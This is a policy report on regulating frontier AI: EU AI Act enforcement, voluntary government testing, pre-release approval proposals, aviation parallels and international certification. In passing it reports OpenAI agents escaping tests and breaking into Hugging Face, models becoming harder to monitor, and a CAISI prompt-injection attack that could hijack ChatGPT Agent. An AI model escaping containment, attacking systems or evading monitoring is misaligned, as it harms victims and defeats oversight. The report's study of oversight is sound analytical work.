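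The strict certificate supports Ball's argument. Cedar would accept it if the certifier charged less than $10 million, and the expected harm would fall by half. But Cedar would much prefer the lax certificate, which would double the harm compared with lawsuits alone. If certifiers compete for clients, the outcome depends on whether the government can recognise a lax certifier and revoke its licence in time. It will often struggle to do so for rare catastrophes.

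A safe harbour also works badly where lawsuits are unlikely to succeed. It may be hard to prove that a model contributed to an attack, or that better safeguards would have prevented it. If victims won only one case in ten, Cedar's expected cost without any safeguards would be $10 million. Cedar would not spend $70 million on a strict certificate to avoid that, though it would still accept a lax one that was cheap enough.

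A weaker form of protection would avoid some of these problems. A court could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims challenge the presumption, for instance with evidence that managers knew of a danger the certifier had missed. Cedar would still have a reason to fix the danger. But the certificate would protect developers less, so fewer might volunteer for certification.

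For catastrophic risks, compulsory safeguards with no safe harbour seem better than either form of protection. In the example, they reduce harm as much as the strict certificate, and victims keep their claims. Cedar pays $15 million more than it would with lawsuits alone, much less than the $100 million of expected harm avoided. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would not achieve this, because Cedar could ignore its verifier's recommendations. Trahan's revision might, if officials used their power to order repairs. Ball's voluntary scheme is more attractive where a legislature will not pass a compulsory one, provided the government is prepared to close down lenient certifiers.

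## Inspection by public authorities

Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would choose and pay their own verifiers. Public inspectors don't depend on the companies they inspect for business, and a company that refuses them access can face legal penalties. But the state has to recruit people who can test frontier models, and the companies it inspects compete for the same specialists and can usually pay them more.

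Public inspectors can face other pressures, since officials may want a company's investment or fear a trade dispute with its home country. The European Commission also has an interest in promoting European developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the most important thing was to speed up the creation of European models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. If the Commission also reads rival American developers' source code, it needs strict confidentiality rules.

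### The EU's powers, step by step

The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office and has had enforcement powers over their developers since August 2, 2026. Suppose the Commission suspects that Cedar did not properly test whether its latest model could carry out cyberattacks.

The Commission would probably begin by asking for documents. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it can request the records that the Act obliges Cedar to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether Cedar is complying. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. Cedar must supply the information. Its lawyers may do so on its behalf, but Cedar remains responsible for their mistakes.

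Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of the enforcement system, because the AI Office can't assess compliance without reliable information. But the developer writes the answers. If it sends a summary of 500 tests, officials may not be able to tell from it whether the tests were any good.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out these evaluations.

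*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the details in July and took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Inspectors may ask for source code, model weights and access to the computers that host the model. They may also inspect and change the model's internal state while they use it. The regulation allows every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. Sam Altman promised outside evaluators roughly this access in September, but OpenAI's November contracts did not provide it.

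The Commission can also make Cedar switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors did, which keeps the test questions secret.

These rules give officials much stronger powers to examine models than to question people. Neither Article 92 nor the July regulation mentions entering a company's offices or questioning its staff. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview employees during investigations, but a company might dispute the legal basis for that right. Officials could use Article 91 to request the minutes of the meeting that approved Cedar's release, but they would have to trust Cedar to send the complete minutes.

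The Commission could struggle to find independent experts. Before appointing one, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research and METR both signed agreements with OpenAI in November, so the Commission would have to weigh those agreements even if it wanted help with another company's model. The rule does not automatically exclude experts with such contracts, and a strict ban would probably leave very few qualified people.

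If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards under Article 93. It can also request that Cedar restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Cedar could instead propose its own fixes during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission could make them binding. In an emergency, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence points, at first sight, to a breach of the Act.

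A company can be fined for ignoring these measures, even though Article 93 calls them "requests". Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if a company breaks the Act's other rules for these models, gives misleading information or refuses access. If Cedar's turnover was €5 billion, it could be fined up to €150 million, compared with the Illinois maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation.

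The fine would be a weaker threat to Alder, which spends heavily on AI but sells very little. The maximum would be €15 million, less than 1% of the $2 billion Alder spent on AI over three years. The power to withdraw a model would matter more, at least if Alder wanted European customers.

A fine could also take a long time. The Commission has to send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

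### What the Commission has done so far

By early December 2026, the Commission had announced requests for information under these powers, but no compulsory evaluation of a model, withdrawal or fine.

The European Commission says its first choice is still "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. It said before August that these would continue and perhaps intensify. It would use formal powers where the talks were not enough. Other European bodies, including the EU's human rights agency, have called for strong enforcement, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

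The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU and saw the process at first hand. August 29 fell on the weekend when Virkkunen publicised the requests.

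A Commission spokesman said more than thirty companies had received the requests for information, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*. Virkkunen later told interviewers that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about twenty received questions on copyright and training data. The safety questions covered security, the use of outside evaluators and how companies monitor a model once it is on the market. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients.

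Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with the August document, although its title, "Simple request for information", could mislead a company into thinking that a reply was optional. Mondaq explains that companies don't have to answer a simple request about some other AI products, but Article 91 makes no such exception for general-purpose models. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had answered (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026), and in early November the AI Office was still analysing the replies.

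On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

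Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. If she is right, a fine for late reporting would not solve the problem, because a company can't report an attack it hasn't noticed. Inspectors would need to examine the companies' monitoring systems as well as their incident reports.

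The requests are better understood as a step before an investigation, since the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against Anthropic or OpenAI. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes them as an investigation.

The Commission may also have to defend its authority over these incidents. Punto Informatico reports that some lawyers argue the Act covers only models already on the market, and the models that broke out were still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

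Under this interpretation, the Commission gains authority over the worst accidents only after they happen. An inspector would be more useful while the company is still deciding how to isolate the test. The Illinois law avoids this problem by expressly covering the risks of models that a developer uses internally. Adding a similar sentence to the AI Act would be safer than relying on a broad reading that a court might reject.

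### Outside evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. It does not explicitly require outside evaluators, although Virkkunen has called using them a duty under the Act. The more specific duty to use them comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

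Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter agree to have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the specific risk, so expertise in hacking would not qualify someone to test whether a model can help make biological weapons. Because the developer finds and appoints the evaluators, this is an external evaluation rather than an inspection.

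One of the Code's two exceptions lets a developer go without an outside evaluator if it has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but the developer also judges who is qualified. It could set demanding conditions on security or confidentiality and report that nobody met them. The AI Office could check for this by asking who applied and why the developer turned them down.

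The other exception is for a model that is about as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. If Cedar made a small change to an approved model, and the new version scored no higher on tests of dangerous skills, it would not need another outside evaluation for the risks those skills pose. Without this exception, evaluators would waste much of their time on trivial updates. But the exception relies on quick tests to show that nothing important has changed, and those tests may miss a new ability that nobody thought to look for.

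According to the Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Meta publicly refused in July 2025, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it accepted the evaluation duty but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in another way. The Commission sent guidance on outside evaluation with its August requests, which also went to Chinese companies, so it may expect much the same from companies that have not signed as from those that have. The Commission would be in a stronger position if the Act required an outside evaluator.

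### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models but have no power to demand access to them. Britain set up its institute in 2023. CAISI succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, which signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

These institutes can often test a model earlier than the EU's inspectors can, because developers voluntarily give them access before release. Testing at that stage lets a company fix a problem before customers encounter it. President Trump's June 2 order invites more of this voluntary testing, with up to 30 days of access to each model.

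CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer on a customer's behalf, shows what a government tester can find. According to OpenAI's September 2025 account, CAISI discovered two security flaws that OpenAI's engineers at first considered useless to an attacker because of other defences. CAISI then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent to follow. The combined attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

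The British institute also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute versions of the models without some of their protections and let it see the misuse monitor's reasoning. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its safeguards in response. Such cooperation might be harder if every report could lead to a fine.

Both examples come from OpenAI's description of tests that it had agreed to. The institutes, like METR, depend on companies inviting them back. A company that expected an embarrassing result could offer them less access or none, and they would have no legal remedy.

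The EU encountered this problem in the spring. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model while European institutions were still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. However, it offered the agency access to Mythos, Agence Europe reports. A Commission spokesman said that once the new powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got any access it needed.

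| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it demand access? | Yes | No | No |
| When does it usually test? | Powers apply mainly after a model reaches the market | Often before release | Often before release |
| Can refusal bring a penalty? | Yes, a fine | No | No |
| Staff or budget | 36 people in the evaluation unit in July 2026 | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 |

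Thirty days would be enough for a useful test of a particular danger, but by Brundage and colleagues' standards it would rarely support more than AAL-1, their lowest assurance level. The best arrangement would combine the voluntary institutes' early access with a legal power that officials could use if a developer stopped cooperating.

### Whether governments have the skill and speed

Critics of public inspection argue that governments will always be behind the companies, and the EU's staffing figures partly support this. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, fewer than four for each of the roughly ten companies that received safety questions. Fortune reported plans for another 38 staff to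 monitor AI companies, but the reports don't show how far these counts overlap.

The budget for outside help was also small at first. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety, including tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. A single large training run can cost many times that amount. Testing a model costs much less than training one, so inspectors don't need to match a developer's spending, but they need enough computing power to test the model at its full capability.

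Virkkunen said that advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate, and that the work needs a very high level of expertise and enough time. The Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, as Mätzler notes, and its scientific panel includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. These appointments help with judgement and test design, but they don't replace the engineers who run the tests every day.

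The evidence on speed is less favourable to the Commission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in mid-July, and the Commission sent its specific questions about such incidents on November 6, nearly four months later. By then METR and Redwood Research had long finished their six days at OpenAI and published a report. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI had invited the investigators and the Commission's powers began only in August. But the Commission had held those powers for three months when it asked the fairly basic question of how many incidents there had been.

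The METR investigation also suggests that a government would not need an enormous staff. Once they had the records, three skilled people using AI tools to help them read learned a great deal about the break-in. A public team of similar ability could do the same, and OpenAI could not restrict which questions the team asked. The Commission's difficulty may have more to do with its habit of starting with letters and dialogue than with the size of its staff.

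CAISI found an attack on ChatGPT Agent that the product's own engineers had thought impossible, which is the best evidence that government testers can have enough skill. Governments also have knowledge that companies lack, including classified information about weapons and about how hostile states attack computer networks. But CAISI's one success doesn't show how often government testers miss problems, and nobody outside the companies can easily count the misses.

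Some inspection, such as comparing release dates with test dates, needs less technical skill than critics suppose. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, calls on the EU to build this kind of inspection capacity, because its most demanding rules still depend on what developers declare about themselves. It urges the EU to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, and to follow requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines.

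The objection therefore applies more strongly to asking governments to judge quickly whether a frontier model is safe than to giving them the right to inspect it. For the hardest tests, the Commission can appoint outside experts under Article 92 and still use its own authority to obtain access. It could also start evaluating one leading model without waiting for another accident, which would give its staff practice and show whether the rights in the July regulation work against a reluctant company.

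## Approval before release and orders to stop

Most of the examiners described so far report on a developer, which then decides whether to release its model. A stricter regime would take that decision away from the developer, either by forbidding release until an examiner is satisfied or by letting an official order a released model off the market. While experts disagree about a model, the first rule would delay its release, whereas the second would leave it in use.

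By December 2026 Congress had passed neither rule, although the MONITOR Act in the Senate would require approval. China already has an approval system for public AI services, but its main purpose is to control their content.

### Who could stop a release

The companies' plans came out within six weeks of each other. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on June 2. On June 10, Amodei called for rules like those for aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed *Advanced AI Framework* alongside his essay. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed a watchdog on July 14 that could screen the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation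 Act in September 2025.

| Proposal | Who tests | Time allowed | What would stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI | A legal deadline of unstated length | Nothing, once CAISI has finished or missed the deadline |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | No limit | Refusing to take part or to hand over material |
| Anthropic | The developer, then an independent evaluator | Not stated | Any of four listed violations |
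| Hassabis | A standards body working with federal agencies and laboratories | Up to 30 days at first | Failing the tests, once they are compulsory |

OpenAI's blueprint would make the evaluation compulsory once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that shares the blueprint's title, objects that an evaluator who can't withhold permission doesn't really control release. She also points out that the duty would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, because a developer could release its model without penalty if the deadline passed.

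Suppose the deadline is 30 days, CAISI can test two models at a time, and each test takes the full 30 days. If five developers each submit a model on March 1, three models can go on sale untested at the end of the month. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. An extra 30 days would let CAISI test two of the remaining three.

OpenAI's position may have hardened since. In September its chief global affairs officer asked Congress for mandatory national rules (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*), including "alignment-evaluation gates before deployment", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The word "gate" suggests that a model could fail, which would go beyond the June plan. Such a gate would need a pass mark and someone with the power to enforce it.

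The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has a harsher penalty but a similar gap. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and supply code, training data or model weights on request. Anyone who deployed such a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. But the ban on deployment depends on cooperation, not test results, so a developer that handed over everything could release a model that had done badly. The bill also leaves unclear whether a cooperative developer must wait for the tests to finish before release. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, so the senators may have meant to set a passing standard later.

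Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that poses unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described his ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time.

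Anthropic's framework is milder than his comparison with aviation suggests. The independent evaluator would review the developer's latest risk report, which would appear at least every six months, and a new model would not have to wait for a fresh review. A government agency could act if it found one of these violations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
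- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use. One of the framework's optional safeguards would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If Cedar's evaluator found no serious danger and the agency's scientists disagreed, the scientists would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had seen too little information. This would make it harder for officials to punish a company for political reasons, which Amodei wants to prevent, but it would also make a lenient evaluator very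 valuable to Cedar. The framework suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

Anthropic's proposal does not define a "significant" risk. It also left policymakers to choose whether the agency or a court would issue orders, though Anthropic's later draft bill assigns the decision to a federal judge. The proposal has wider coverage than the American rules discussed earlier. A developer would be covered if it had a model trained with more than 10^25 operations and either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development. That would include Dogwood, the wealthy company with an efficiently trained model, and Alder in any year when its research spending passed $1 billion.

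Only Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes that every frontier model should eventually have to pass a test before its developer can offer it in the United States. He bases his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokers fund and a federal commission supervises. FINRA inspects brokers, writes rules for them, and can fine or expel them. It does not test each investment before a broker may sell it, so Hassabis borrows its funding and legal form more than its daily work.

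His standards body would decide which models count as frontier models by their scores on capability tests, regardless of where they were made or whether their weights are public. It would test for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Developers would help write the first tests, but the body should later write secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

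Developers would begin by submitting models voluntarily. Hassabis does not say what score would count as a pass, who would decide when the tests were reliable enough to become compulsory, or what would happen if testing took longer than 30 days. He also wants the assessments to check good practices such as watermarking AI-generated images, and it is unclear whether a missing watermark could keep a model off the market. The body should be able to block a model for only some of the things the assessments check.

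### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Article 17 applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials also test the service, and providers normally wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch, so the system works much like a licence.

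China's regime sets numerical pass marks, which the American proposals lack. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document listing 31 risks for providers to assess. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

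These numbers suit the system's purpose. The Interim Measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. The 31 risks also include discrimination, infringement of people's rights and unreliable answers. An official can usually recognise a forbidden answer by reading it, and a few bad answers in a hundred may be tolerable. A 5% failure rate would be alarming if the failures were answers that helped someone build a biological weapon, and only a specialist could tell whether such an answer was useful.

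The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the filing requirement would not cover a dangerous model that a company used only internally. The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025. This shows that a state can run approval before release on a large scale, but it is weaker evidence that a state could judge catastrophic risk that way.

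### Release first, with a power to halt

The FRONTIER Act would not require approval before release, but the Secretary of Commerce could consider an emergency order once a verifier reported an "imminent catastrophic risk". How often verifiers reported such a risk would depend partly on what "imminent" means.

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under a literal reading, a present risk qualifies even if the harm is years away. If Cedar's model might help someone build a weapon in 2029, the risk exists today. A verifier could feel obliged to refer almost any serious finding, and the Secretary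 would struggle to tell which referrals were urgent. Congress could fix this by requiring that the harm itself be likely to occur soon.

The size of the harm also matters. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, which is a kind of conduct the definition covers. But there is no public sign that it caused close to $1 billion in damage. To justify an order in such a case, officials would have to show that the same model could foreseeably cause far greater harm.

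An emergency order should also have an end date and quick court review. One of Anthropic's options would let the agency impose a temporary remedy when catastrophe was imminent. The remedy would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This seems a good compromise, because officials often have to act before the evidence is complete, and a company should not lose its product indefinitely over a suspicion. Without a time limit, a company could usually still challenge the order in court, but its model might stay off the market for months during the case.

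The US government has already restricted access to models without a law written for the purpose. On June 12, two days after Amodei's essay, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* treats the measure as a recall. Rules for emergency orders would therefore restrain officials as well as give them power, since officials would have to state a finding and defend it.

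An order to stop works best when the developer runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off. It is nearly useless once a developer has released an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. Khan makes the related point that developers can't file incident reports about uses they can't see. The case for approval before release is therefore much stronger for open-weight models than for models offered only through a company's own service. A legislature could require approval for open-weight models and rely on emergency orders for the others, though this would place the heavier burden on developers who share their work.

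### How aviation certification works, and how it failed

Amodei compares AI with aircraft because both are useful, complicated and able to kill many people. Before an airline can fly a new kind of airliner in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must issue a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the safety rules. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that it meets each one. Calculations, laboratory tests and test flights follow. The FAA has said that certifying a wholly new design usually takes five to nine years. The manufacturer also needs approval for its production system, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate.

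The FAA can't check every part of an airliner itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can go wrong. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. The original design let it move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees each time it acted. Boeing later raised this limit to 2.5 degrees, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change before the agency certified the aircraft in 2017.

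Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. After investigating, a House committee found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had failed to pass on safety concerns. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in that role reported undue pressure. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020.

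Licensed verifiers would be more independent than Boeing's checkers, who were Boeing employees, but they would still depend on the developer for information. Boeing changed its product after the original assessment, as an AI developer might loosen a filter after an audit, and the examiner's approval was only as reliable as what the company had told it.

The Boeing 737 MAX case also counts against relying on a power to halt. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The agency grounded it only after the second crash, and after many other countries had done so. An official who can stop a popular product may still hesitate, because stopping it causes immediate disruption and the accident may never happen. A law could reduce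 this hesitation by requiring the official to publish a decision, with reasons, within a few days of a serious warning.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Under aviation's agreed standard for failure, no single fault may cause a catastrophe, and FAA guidance allows a catastrophic failure only about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such rates from tests of individual parts and long experience with similar aircraft. Frontier AI has no comparable figure, and the terms "unacceptable", "significant" and "pass" do not specify one. Researchers also can't calculate the chance that a model will help a terrorist the way engineers can calculate the chance that a valve will stick, because the terrorist will look for weaknesses the tests missed.

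Aviation also concentrates its checks before a new airliner carries passengers, when it can harm few people besides its test crew. A frontier model can do serious damage before release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that OpenAI says nobody should pursue fully autonomous AI development, in which AI builds the next generation of AI by itself, until it can be done safely. That development could happen entirely inside a company, and a rule that applies only to release would not cover it.

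The FAA's treatment of test flights may be a better precedent for AI than the type certificate. A manufacturer needs an experimental certificate before it can fly a prototype, and the certificate can limit where the aircraft flies and who is on board. An AI law could similarly require permission, or at least advance notice and minimum precautions, before a developer let a highly capable model run unsupervised or attempt hacking tasks. Inspectors could enforce such a rule without a precise estimate of the chance of disaster, for example by checking that the test computers were cut off from the internet.

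### Is licensing workable?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that licensing AI development is neither feasible nor effective, and they extended the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). One reason they give is that licensing can prevent misuse only if every capable developer obeys. As training becomes cheaper, more people will be able to build a given model, including people abroad who ignore the rules. Governments would then need increasingly intrusive surveillance to enforce a ban.

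A licence could be useful even if it only delayed the spread of a dangerous ability. If the leading developers can build a model a year before anyone else, software companies have a year to repair the flaws it can find. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April followed similar reasoning. But a delay helps only if defenders use the time well, and it helps less against biological weapons because vaccines and stockpiles take longer to prepare than software repairs.

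Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety is not a property of a model by itself. A fraudulent email can look just like a legitimate one, so a request to write it often doesn't reveal the user's intent. An examiner who tests only the model will either miss such misuse or demand that the model refuse many innocent requests. This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe for every purpose, but a weaker one to testing whether it evades its developer's control or gives detailed help with a weapon that has no innocent use. Examiners can also test the model together with its filters and monitoring, as OpenAI's blueprint proposes.

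Their alternative is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks from any source. They worry that licensing would leave the world dependent on a few companies, so that one weakness in a popular model would affect everyone. Governments can pursue both resilience and licensing, and OpenAI and Anthropic both propose public spending on defences alongside their rules for developers. A government with little money or expertise might still have to choose, and better hospitals and computer security would be useful even if the fears about AI proved exaggerated.

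Amodei gives another reason for caution, based on his own company's experience. He warns that under a rigid list of safety requirements, 95% of the compliance effort could go to requirements that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest dangers aren't on the list at all. A company can rewrite its own rules when this happens, but a legislature is slower. He still concludes that the dangers are now clear enough for binding rules.

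The politics are also difficult. CSIS found that, as of June 2026, the strictest state bills had failed, while milder ones resembling existing industry practice had become law. Some critics suspect that large developers want licensing because it would protect them from competitors.

The objections are strongest against a general licence that declares a model safe. They are weaker against a narrower rule that bars a developer from releasing a model until an independent examiner, given enough time and access, has tested it for a few named dangers. Officials can check those conditions without an agreed measure of safety, much as Anthropic's second and third violations would require. A court could then decide the harder cases, in which a proper examination had found a serious danger but the developer still wanted to release the model.

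## International certification and inspection

A government can keep a dangerous model off its own market, but it usually can't stop a company abroad from training one. Even the EU's powers over foreign developers depend on those developers doing business in Europe. Proposals to address this fall into three groups. An international body could certify that each country supervises its developers properly, international inspectors could visit laboratories and data centres, or countries could agree to accept each other's audits.

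By December 2026, no treaty had established any of these arrangements for frontier AI. Governments had gone no further than two joint declarations and a dialogue between the United States and China.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

A detailed plan for certifying countries comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would not need to examine a developer such as Cedar at all. It would examine whether Cedar's home country has suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. The plan works in five steps:

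1. States agree on minimum standards for how a country should supervise AI.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and sets up a regulator.
3. The organisation checks the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it, and certifies the country if both are good enough.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.
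5. A country that lets its supervision slip loses its certificate, and with it access to those markets.

Suppose Alder is based in Eastland, an invented country. Eastland's law copies the international standard word for word, but its regulator has four staff and has never visited a data centre. Eastland would fail the third step, and Alder would lose its customers in certified countries even if it ran a very safe laboratory. Alder would have a good reason to lobby for a better regulator. By contrast, a careless developer in a well-run country would keep its access to foreign markets until the national regulator caught it.

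Trager and colleagues suggest that the standards could require each country to issue three kinds of licence. The first would cover models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 operations, and the second would cover the companies that train them. The third would cover data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 specialised chips, and these data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The example threshold for models is a hundredth of the one in American laws, so a regime starting now would probably need a higher one.

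International sanctions often fail because each country would rather leave the expense of punishing an offender to others. To avoid this, countries could be certified only if their laws include the trade bans. A country that kept buying from the offender would then lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues accept that this version would be harder to start, and that one large market leaving could lead others to drop the bans.

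The plan borrows from three existing regimes, in which an international body assesses countries and other governments or businesses act on the results.

| Field | What the international body does | What can happen to a country that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | The International Civil Aviation Organization audits each country's oversight of aviation and publishes the results | The US aviation authority can bar the country's airlines |
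| Shipping | The International Maritime Organization audits its member states | Foreign ports can detain the country's ships or turn them away |
| Money laundering | The Financial Action Task Force assesses a country's laws and how well its authorities enforce them | The country can appear on a public "grey" or "black" list |

Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the money-laundering recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This is good evidence that outside pressure can make governments change their rules, but weaker evidence that there is less money laundering, which they concede is hard to measure. They also note that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew enormously, though better aircraft surely account for much of that improvement.

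The import ban would be much harder to enforce for AI than for aviation. Airport officials can see which country an aircraft comes from, but a customs officer can't tell whether a toy's designer used a model trained in Eastland. A ban on buying AI services directly from Eastland, together with controls on chips, would be more practical. It might also be easier to defend under international trade law. That law allows restrictions for safety and security, but a government may have to show that they help achieve their aim and that no milder measure would work.

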